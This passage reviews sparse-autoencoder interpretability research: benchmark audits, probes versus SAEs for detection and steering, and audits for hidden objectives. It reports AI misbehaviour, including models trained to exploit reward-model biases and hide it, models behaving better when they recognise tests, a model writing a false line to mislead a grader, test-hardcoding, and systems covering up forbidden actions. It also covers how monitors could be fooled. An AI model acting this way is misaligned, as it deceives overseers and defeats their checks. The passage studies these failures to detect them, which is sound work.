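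SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose it learns to recognise professors from biographies in which every professor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so it can rely on gender. SCR removes the latents most associated with gender and tests the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 60 to 72 percent, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 90 percent, the score is the 12-point gain divided by the 30-point gap, or 0.4.

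For TPP, suppose that removing the latents for "nurse" lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and lowers the accuracy of the classifiers for other professions by an average of 5. The score is the difference, 15 points, or 0.15.

*SAEBench* found that better reconstruction did not reliably mean better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures. Most designs got worse at separating concepts as their dictionaries grew, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. *SAEBench* advises against combining the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. It also warns that tests with labelled concepts cover only a small fraction of an SAE's latents.

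### Auditing the benchmark

SCR and TPP, the two measures that failed Chanin's audit, are among the five on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and ran the tests at checkpoints during training. With 50 or more latents removed, TPP scores fell over training for all four SAEs. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the standard setting of ten latents. Taken at face value, these results would mean that training made the SAEs worse, although their reconstruction and most other scores improved.

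Chanin made a more direct check with synthetic data, using SynthSAEBench to compare 35 trained SAEs with a perfect one built by hand. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents removed, trained SAEs whose directions matched the true features more closely tended to score lower on SCR (rank correlation −0.64). TPP scores had almost no correlation with this match at the standard TPP setting. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when the target concepts involved features the SAE could be expected to learn. SCR and TPP should therefore not count as evidence for Matryoshka SAEs' lead in the benchmark, but at typical L0 levels these SAEs also did best on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

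Users usually have to choose between similar SAEs. To test whether the benchmark helps them choose, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many smaller dictionaries each training step used, with three random seeds per version. For each metric, Chanin calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the version and how much came from the seed or the checkpoint. In simulations with pure noise, the version accounted for more than 20 percent of the variation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

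Only 7 of 34 metrics passed that mark. Four were basic training measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The others were RAVEL's main score and a larger probing suite at two settings. The count is a little misleading because many of the 34 are the same test at different settings. The four versions may also have been about equally good in some respects, leaving no difference for a metric to detect. Still, someone who ran SCR once at its standard setting would have picked a different winner with each of the three seeds.

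The larger probing suite, sae-probes, was the most reliable test of latent quality in the audit. It uses 113 datasets, compared with 5 in the original sparse probing test, and tunes each classifier using held-out examples. It separated the four very different SAEs well throughout training. But it is one of the tests that a shuffled decoder passes, so it measures only which inputs make latents fire. It also can't be used to determine whether SAE latents are better than a classifier trained directly on the activations.

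### The smallest difference worth trusting

Even with the same SAE, a benchmark gives slightly different scores when the random seed changes, because the seed affects things such as which examples it uses. Chanin ran each test five times on one public SAE and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the gap is unlikely to be noise:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

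Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence when $s$ comes from five runs.

For sparse probing with one latent, $s$ was 0.009, so the smallest trustworthy difference is 0.035. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the trained SAE scored 0.721 and the frozen decoder scored 0.692. If each score came from a single run, the gap of 0.029 would be too small to trust. On the larger probing suite, $s$ was only 0.001 and the smallest trustworthy difference was 0.004, so the same gap would be convincing.

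By the same reasoning, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the threshold to about 0.020 for sparse probing. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, but their scores varied by more than this from run to run, and the gap was not statistically significant. Chanin's threshold covers only the randomness in the benchmark, and retraining the SAE adds more. In the test with similar Matryoshka SAEs, the training seed accounted for 71 percent of the variation in one-latent sparse probing. The threshold is also based on only one SAE, and the noise can differ by a factor of about two on others.

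### Controls to run, and what they cost

The cheapest controls need no training. The costs below are approximate and assume an SAE of the size that Korznikov and colleagues trained.

| Control | What it checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the benchmark with new seeds | Whether a gap between two SAEs exceeds the noise in the test | 2 hours on an H100 GPU and $1.50 in API fees per run of all six tests |
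| Randomise the whole SAE and match its L0 | What score an SAE can get without learning | One benchmark run |
| Shuffle the decoder | Whether the score depends on the latents' directions | One benchmark run |
| Train a second SAE from a new seed | Whether the result survives retraining | 12 hours on an A100 GPU, plus a benchmark run |
| Train the three frozen controls | How much the score depends on each trained part | 36 hours on an A100, plus three benchmark runs |
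| Train an SAE on a randomised model | Whether the score depends on what the model learned | About the same as a second SAE |

Someone who has downloaded a public SAE can run the first three in a day. The shuffled decoder matters most to users who plan to steer, because a high probing score is no evidence that the directions are right.

The frozen controls are more useful to someone claiming that a new design finds better features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the controls on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds where possible, and comparing the gaps one measure at a time. Training all three controls with three seeds each would take about 108 hours on an A100, which is modest for a research group but a lot for a user who only wants to check a dashboard.

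## Detecting and steering behaviour, compared with simpler methods

The two most common uses of an interpretability product are detecting a behaviour and controlling it. Simpler methods can do both. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples can train a probe directly on the model's activations to detect a behaviour, and someone who wants different behaviour can ask for it in the prompt. A dictionary is worth training only if it works better than these methods or does something they can't.

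### Detection with labelled examples

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared ordinary probes with SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet is happy. Both kinds of probe started from Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text. The ordinary probes used the whole activation, while the SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

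The team expected SAEs to help most when the data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts is less able to fit noise. They tried as few as two training examples, very unbalanced classes, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. They also tested on texts that differed from the training texts.

For most of these tests, the researchers imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. They checked whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods improved the result on new data. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding them gave no meaningful improvement. Where the validation data would have been misleading, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly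 with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

A latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent did fire in several languages, so each latent has to be checked individually for whether it works across languages.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. When their own SAE probes used each latent's activation on the last token, they beat the ordinary methods on only 2.2 percent of datasets. Using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised the share to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes were also given a good way to combine tokens, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

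### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to a real product, detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training. Some examples separated harmful intent from harmful words. For instance, a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters counted as harmless, while a dangerous request framed as role-play counted as harmful.

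A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test set. No single latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to do better. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. The SAE also lost some of the relevant information. Probes trained on its reconstructions did only 0.002 worse than probes trained on the original activations on familiar test data, but 0.048 worse on unfamiliar data.

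The team then cut back its research on SAEs. Its reasons included this experiment, failures in steering and unlearning, known faults such as absorption, and the small number of clear successes elsewhere.

Sam Marks objected that the experiment tested a different idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, probes limited to a few latents might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. Smith and colleagues had suggested one possible reason, that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Marks would consider it a fairer test if a person read the labels and excluded latents that looked irrelevant. His objection is a good defence of SAEs as descriptions of a model, but it is less useful to someone choosing a detector, who can get 0.999 from a linear probe.

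By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team was calling its new approach "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest methods first, and developing new ones only when those fail. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Subtracting a direction for that recognition from the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8 percent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

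A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. That is a reason for some researchers to keep studying feature dictionaries, but it doesn't give a company a reason to buy one.

### Two detectors built for use

The best evidence in favour of SAE probes comes from a commercial project. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the detector had to be trained on synthetic messages but work on real ones. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on English and Japanese text. A classifier used the latents to label each token as personal data or not.

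On real messages, this classifier found more of the personal data than any probe trained on raw activations, and Rakuten deployed it. Goodfire suggests several reasons its result differs from the earlier ones. The change from invented to real data may have been larger, the task was to classify tokens instead of whole prompts, and the dictionary was fairly small for the model, which should reduce feature splitting. Much of the data was Japanese, and on English alone the SAE probes had no advantage.

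DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and did better at finding at least half of it. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a company already running one probe can add another for almost no extra cost. The SAE probe was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than prompting a large model that performed comparably. But that saving comes from reading a small model's activations, so an ordinary probe would have it too. Podcast notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* list personal data among the tasks where SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations, so even Goodfire does not seem to have settled which works better here.

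Goodfire's more recent *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors for reward hacking that do not use SAE latents. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by a shortcut, such as copying the answer key, instead of doing the task. The researchers found a direction by comparing average activations on simple, made-up coding examples, then looked at which internet texts activated it most. One text was about manufacturers building computers that are fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. People label SAE latents in the same way, and the method works just as well on a direction that came from labelled data.

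Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning. It also found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks. These rates cover behaviour ranging from copying a memorised solution to reasoning about hidden tests, so they do not measure deliberate sabotage.

### How many alarms are real

If half of all attempts involve reward hacking, most alarms from a decent detector will be correct. Rare behaviour is much harder to monitor. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else, and one transcript in 1,000 contains the behaviour. In a million transcripts there are 1,000 real cases, of which it catches 950. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones:

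$$\frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 0.087$$

Only about 9 percent of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. A balanced test set hides this problem, as it does with label scores. AUROC also hides it, because AUROC does not depend on how common the behaviour is.

A detector that takes little compute can still be useful as a first filter. It has reduced a million transcripts to 10,940, which a slower check, perhaps by a large language model, can go through. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it keeps about 902 real cases and 100 false alarms, so about 90 percent of the transcripts that reach a person are real cases. But the two checks will probably make mistakes on some of the same transcripts. A buyer should ask for the false-alarm rate on the company's own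 ordinary traffic.

### Steering on AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For steering, they gave Gemma 2 models ordinary instructions while pushing them towards a concept. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

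$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model that only repeats the word "bridge" scores 0 even though it includes the concept.

These are average scores over two layers each of the 2B and 9B models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
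| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection, which suggests that many of the automatic labels were poor. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, about the same as the chosen latents, although it may have relied on wording typical of the machine-written test passages. Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so a good detection score is no reason to expect a direction to steer the model well.

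With every method, stronger steering also made the model follow instructions less well. At earlier layers, it eventually made the target concept appear less often too. AxBench does not test whether a steered model can still do arithmetic or write working code, so anyone who plans to deploy a steered model should test it on unrelated tasks, with steering on and off.

### Better ways to choose latents

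Part of the SAEs' poor result came from choosing the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to certain words in the input from latents that make certain words more likely in the output, and find that few do both. To identify the second kind, they amplify a latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check whether the words its direction should promote become more likely. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data.

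One latent that fired on the word "primary" had almost no effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. Another, whose direction promoted "hair", scored zero on the input test and high on the output test. With that latent turned up, the model continued a sentence about seeing someone by describing a girl whose hair was "a mess".

Wu and colleagues' SAE steering scored 0.19 at layer 20 of the 9B model. Arad and colleagues scored 0.55 after removing latents with low output scores, close to LoRA's 0.60 but far below prompting's 1.08. Their setup scored 0.29 without the filter, so filtering accounts for only the rise from 0.29 to 0.55. Filtering also removes the concepts that are hardest to steer, so the 0.55 average seems to cover an easier set of concepts than LoRA's 0.60.

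In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They matched latents to tags such as "baseball", kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, this did about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. The result shows that well-labelled latents often have the effect their labels suggest, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for whatever concept a customer asks for. They call steering a form of controlled damage and recommend it more for research than for production.

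Combining latents may improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour were not the best set for steering it. The paper suggests adding related latents that feature splitting had separated.

The alternatives have also improved. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on AxBench's concepts with Gemma 2 2B, up from about 0.64 in the original paper. The SAE results above are for the 9B model, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a method that matches the 2025 LoRA score may still perform worse than LoRA does now.

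### Finding concepts nobody thought to label

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of these results but argue that they concern the wrong task. Detection and steering start with a concept the user has already named, but SAEs, they argue, are more useful for finding concepts the user doesn't yet know to look for. For example, a publisher might ask what makes people click on headlines. A probe can test whether surprise matters only if somebody thinks of surprise first, whereas an SAE provides a long list of candidates to check. Lindsey and colleagues' work on poems is this kind of search, since they were looking for whatever the model represented at the end of a line.

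An SAE helped DeepMind find a flaw in the data for its experiment on harmful intent. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They fixed the data before running the final comparison, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

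Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find similar problems, then tested whether simpler methods could find them too. One latent separated human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mostly on punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The team then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it was also most active on punctuation. A latent for ungrammatical text helped the team find mislabelled sentences in a grammar dataset, and logistic regression could find such sentences as well. The SAE was still quicker to use because its latents already had labels and example texts.

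In a larger test case, *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terror in a small Qwen model. Their list is far more detailed than those four categories, and includes latents for the web addresses of adult sites and for slang terms for sex workers. But they found the latents by comparing queries that contained a concept from one of the four categories with rewritten queries that did not, so the list would not cover a fifth kind of risk. The labels are also rough. In the setting that produced the most latents, predictions from the labels had an average correlation of 0.29 with the real activations.

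The defence's distinction between a list of candidates and a detector is sound, but whether SAEs produce the best list is less clear. One of the DeepMind authors, replying to Marks, compared SAEs to clustering and other general pattern-finding methods, and doubted that SAEs had been shown to beat methods that need no access to the model. Marks sees more value in a third use, where the user knows the unwanted concept but has no data that isolate it. One example uses biographies in which gender and profession are correlated, as in the SCR test. A person can read the SAE's labels and remove the latents for gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

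### Using internal signals as rewards

A detector can also be used in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire used a readout of a model's internal signs of hallucination as the reward in reinforcement learning, and reported 58 percent fewer hallucinations. The readout is appealing because it gives a score immediately, whereas checking every claim in a long answer against outside sources is slow.

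Training that rewards a low reading may not stop a model from making things up. The model may keep doing so while its activations change so that the detector no longer registers it. The reward doesn't distinguish this from a real improvement, so the developer could be left with a model that still makes things up and a detector that no longer works.

Goodfire replies that the readout can run on a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text that the trained model writes. Changes in the trained model's own activations then can't affect the score, which rules out the most direct way for training to defeat the readout. The trained model could still learn to phrase false claims in a way that misleads the readout, so the result needs a check that wasn't used in training, such as people comparing a sample of answers with reliable sources.

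For reward hacking, Goodfire proposes less direct uses of its monitors, such as pausing a training run when they detect a hack, or finding and repairing broken tasks that can only be passed by cheating. Repairing a task removes the reason to cheat without training the model against the monitor. Discarding only the flagged attempts would be riskier, because the hacks left in the training data would be the ones the monitor missed.

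## Searching language models for hidden behaviour

Unlike someone building a detector, an auditor usually doesn't know in advance which behaviour to look for. The auditor is trying to find out whether training has given the model an unintended habit or aim that questioning the model doesn't reveal. The auditor reads the model's internals to form hypotheses, tests each one by another method, and records what the search did not cover.

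### From a reading to a cause

Anthropic followed this procedure when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early training versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe a single activation in ordinary text. In one conversation, Russian appeared in the descriptions before the user mentioned vodka. When the team changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

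They then examined five conversations that each switched to a different language. The descriptions kept naming the language the model was about to use and almost never named any other foreign language, so the NLA was not mentioning languages at random.

The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from trivial cues. The team suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but left the replies in the original language. They later found training examples that matched. This is good evidence because the hypothesis predicted an unusual error that anyone with the data could check for without an NLA. Retraining the model without those examples would test the cause more directly.

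NLAs helped the team trace another fault to training data. The model kept writing 48 as the answer to a maths problem, although its own working gave 24. The team already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers.

In a third case, the user asked the model to run a calculation with a code tool, which the team had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer instead of the tool's. The team checked this with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

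Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of where 491 came from, but it can't show whether the model intended to deceive.

OpenAI used SAEs to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared how active a model's SAE latents were before and after such training. Several of the latents that became more active seemed to represent types of character. The most important, which they called a "toxic persona" latent, fired strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters.

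They confirmed its role by steering. Turning the latent up in the original model produced misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models made such answers less common. The second result is more informative because it suggests that the misaligned models were relying on that direction. But the researchers knew that the model misbehaved and had the original for comparison, advantages that an auditor may lack.

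### The auditing game

Successful investigations don't show how often auditors miss something, so researchers test auditors on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built for an auditing game. Four teams that had not been involved in its training looked for its concealed objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

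The objective was to exploit faults in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. In a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the training text included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditor who notices that the model puts chocolate in every recipe must still find the common cause of these behaviours to win.

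Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that interpretability tools helped auditors win the early games by leading them back to the training data. Bricken and colleagues found the same dependence on training data when they replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the target model's training data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked largely as a search engine for text that gave away the hidden behaviour. Such a search is useful to a developer, but an outside auditor rarely has the training data, and some unwanted aims may not come from any identifiable set of documents.

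Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA and an SAE on general text only and gave them to an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents that had the NLA but no access to the target's training data found the root cause in 12 to 15 percent of audits. Agents without the NLA found it in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical success, the agent first got the model to add chocolate to a recipe. It then ran the NLA over the reply and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. The NLA mainly helped agents connect a strange behaviour to its cause. It didn't help them find significantly more of the strange behaviours.

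The test favoured the NLA in some ways. The NLA's training started from a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford paper. This is a fair advantage, since an auditor with access to a production model's weights could do the same. The choice of layer is harder to defend, because the team used both tools on a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias, and a real auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose. Output from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The team also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, though two researchers graded 22 reports by hand to check that the new rules were reasonable.

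Access to training data could matter more than any of these tools. When agents could search the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they often found these documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse. They seemed to assume the problem came from later training and spent most of their time searching that data.

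### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool that works on one model organism may fail on another. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

The team planted each behaviour by training on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the resulting models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them to conceal it. The weaker method used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two planting methods and the two concealment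 methods gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
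| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations. Text completion makes the target model continue plain text outside the chat format, another tool makes it write what the user might say next, and prefilling forces it to begin its reply with chosen words. These tools helped only when a second language model wrote many different prompts for them and returned all the results.

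The five tools that used the target's internals were less effective. SAEs and the logit lens made little difference on any kind of target. Steering based on text that draws out confessions beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, also beat it on 8. The benefit was mostly limited to the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessions. The five tools raised the average success rate on these targets from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on targets with the stronger training.

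SAEs did help with one model, which opposed AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 audits of the same model with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

### When the evidence was there and the agent missed it

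Sometimes the agent failed even though a tool had returned the right evidence. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but didn't check whether the model was writing answers for particular tests.

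Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Agents also ignored useful tools, and never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. In other audits, agents were distracted by a tool that steered models towards honesty, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agents investigated those instead. Agents that read Petri's transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents that read the transcripts used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation.

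The results therefore measure an agent and a tool together. A poor score doesn't show that the SAE lacked the information, because a stronger agent might have used the same clues better. The SAE tool in AuditBench took the target's activations on 50 general prompts and listed the strongest latents at each token, after a filter had removed incoherent readings. Most of those latents would have been unrelated to the planted behaviour. The 68-adapter audit by Shone and Dunlap used a more capable auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, and compared each model with its version before fine-tuning, which narrowed the search to what training had changed.

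### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Auditors can check their findings against a planted behaviour, but they have no known answer to check against when they ask whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it. This question matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the Anthropic audit that Neel Nanda discussed at the start of his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

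One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspected anything, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for situations in which suspicion should rise or fall and checked whether the NLA readings changed in the same direction.

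The researchers first compared how often the model seemed aware of being tested in tests and in real use. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's output in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if a grader flagged any of the 50 descriptions. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations on claude.ai. It never wrote that it suspected a test in the destructive-coding runs. The grader also flagged 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts, but both were conversations about designing tests.

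For the second check, they steered the model with a direction that represents being tested. Measured awareness rose on all six tests they tried when they turned the direction up, and fell when they turned it down. This may be partly circular, because steering changes the activations that the NLA reads. For the third check, Claude rewrote the prompts from 11 tests to look more realistic. A formal chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

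Together, these checks are decent evidence that NLA readings track something related to awareness of tests. The percentages themselves mean little, because a single flagged description out of 50 counts as awareness, so the 26 percent figure could come from as few as one description in about 190. The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than awareness appeared in the model's own writing, and even tokens right beside an explicit mention of a test had descriptions that didn't refer to one.

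NLA readings also suggested that a model was reasoning about how to fool a grader. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA readings described this line as a way to mislead the grader. The false line is visible in the model's output, but the output contains no reasoning about misleading the grader, so the evidence for that motive comes from the NLA.

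The team's experiment with rewards for even numbers offers some support, because editing a description of the reward changed what Opus 4.6 did. But that behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public API.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey gives models' unwritten reasoning as one of the main reasons for the change in the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities, announced in December 2026. Developers currently catch many problems by reading what models write, including their reasoning. Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

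This work is also a response to incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was responding to when it acted, but its written explanation may be incomplete or false. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

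These priorities suit the methods described here, which have been most convincing when investigators started with a known incident, such as the Russian replies, and could check the suspected cause. A general search for problems is much harder.

### How much a clean audit shows

If an audit finds nothing, the model may have nothing to hide, or the audit may have missed it. How much the result should reassure anyone depends on how often the same audit finds a problem that is there. If $p$ is the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, and $d$ is the chance that the audit would find it, the probability after a clean result is:

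$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose a model has a 10 percent probability of having a hidden objective before an audit, and the audit never reports an objective that isn't there. If the audit catches 15 percent of hidden objectives, the top of the NLA range in the auditing game, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 8.6 percent. If it catches 58 percent, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers the probability to 4.5 percent.

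Ten independent audits with a 15 percent success rate would lower the probability to about 2 percent. Repeated audits with the same tool would lower it less because they share blind spots. If the tool reads the wrong layer, it will probably miss the objective every time. None of the five internal tools in AuditBench helped the agent discover that the target model flattered Anthropic researchers. Having the target write the user's next message exposed this in 14 or 15 of 16 audits on two versions of the model, because it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

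The value of $d$ for a real model is also unknown, and tests with planted behaviours probably overestimate it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. An aim that developed gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely and be harder to find. Among planted behaviours, the average success rate across tools fell from 51.3 percent on the easiest kind of target to 22.2 percent on the hardest, and nobody knows which kind is closest to a behaviour that develops naturally.

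A particular method may also be unable to reveal some information. An SAE can't show a concept for which it has no latent, and an NLA may not be able to put some of a model's information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor whose trigger the model can't describe, although other methods can detect it in the activations. Using several kinds of tool reduces this risk if they don't all fail for the same reason.

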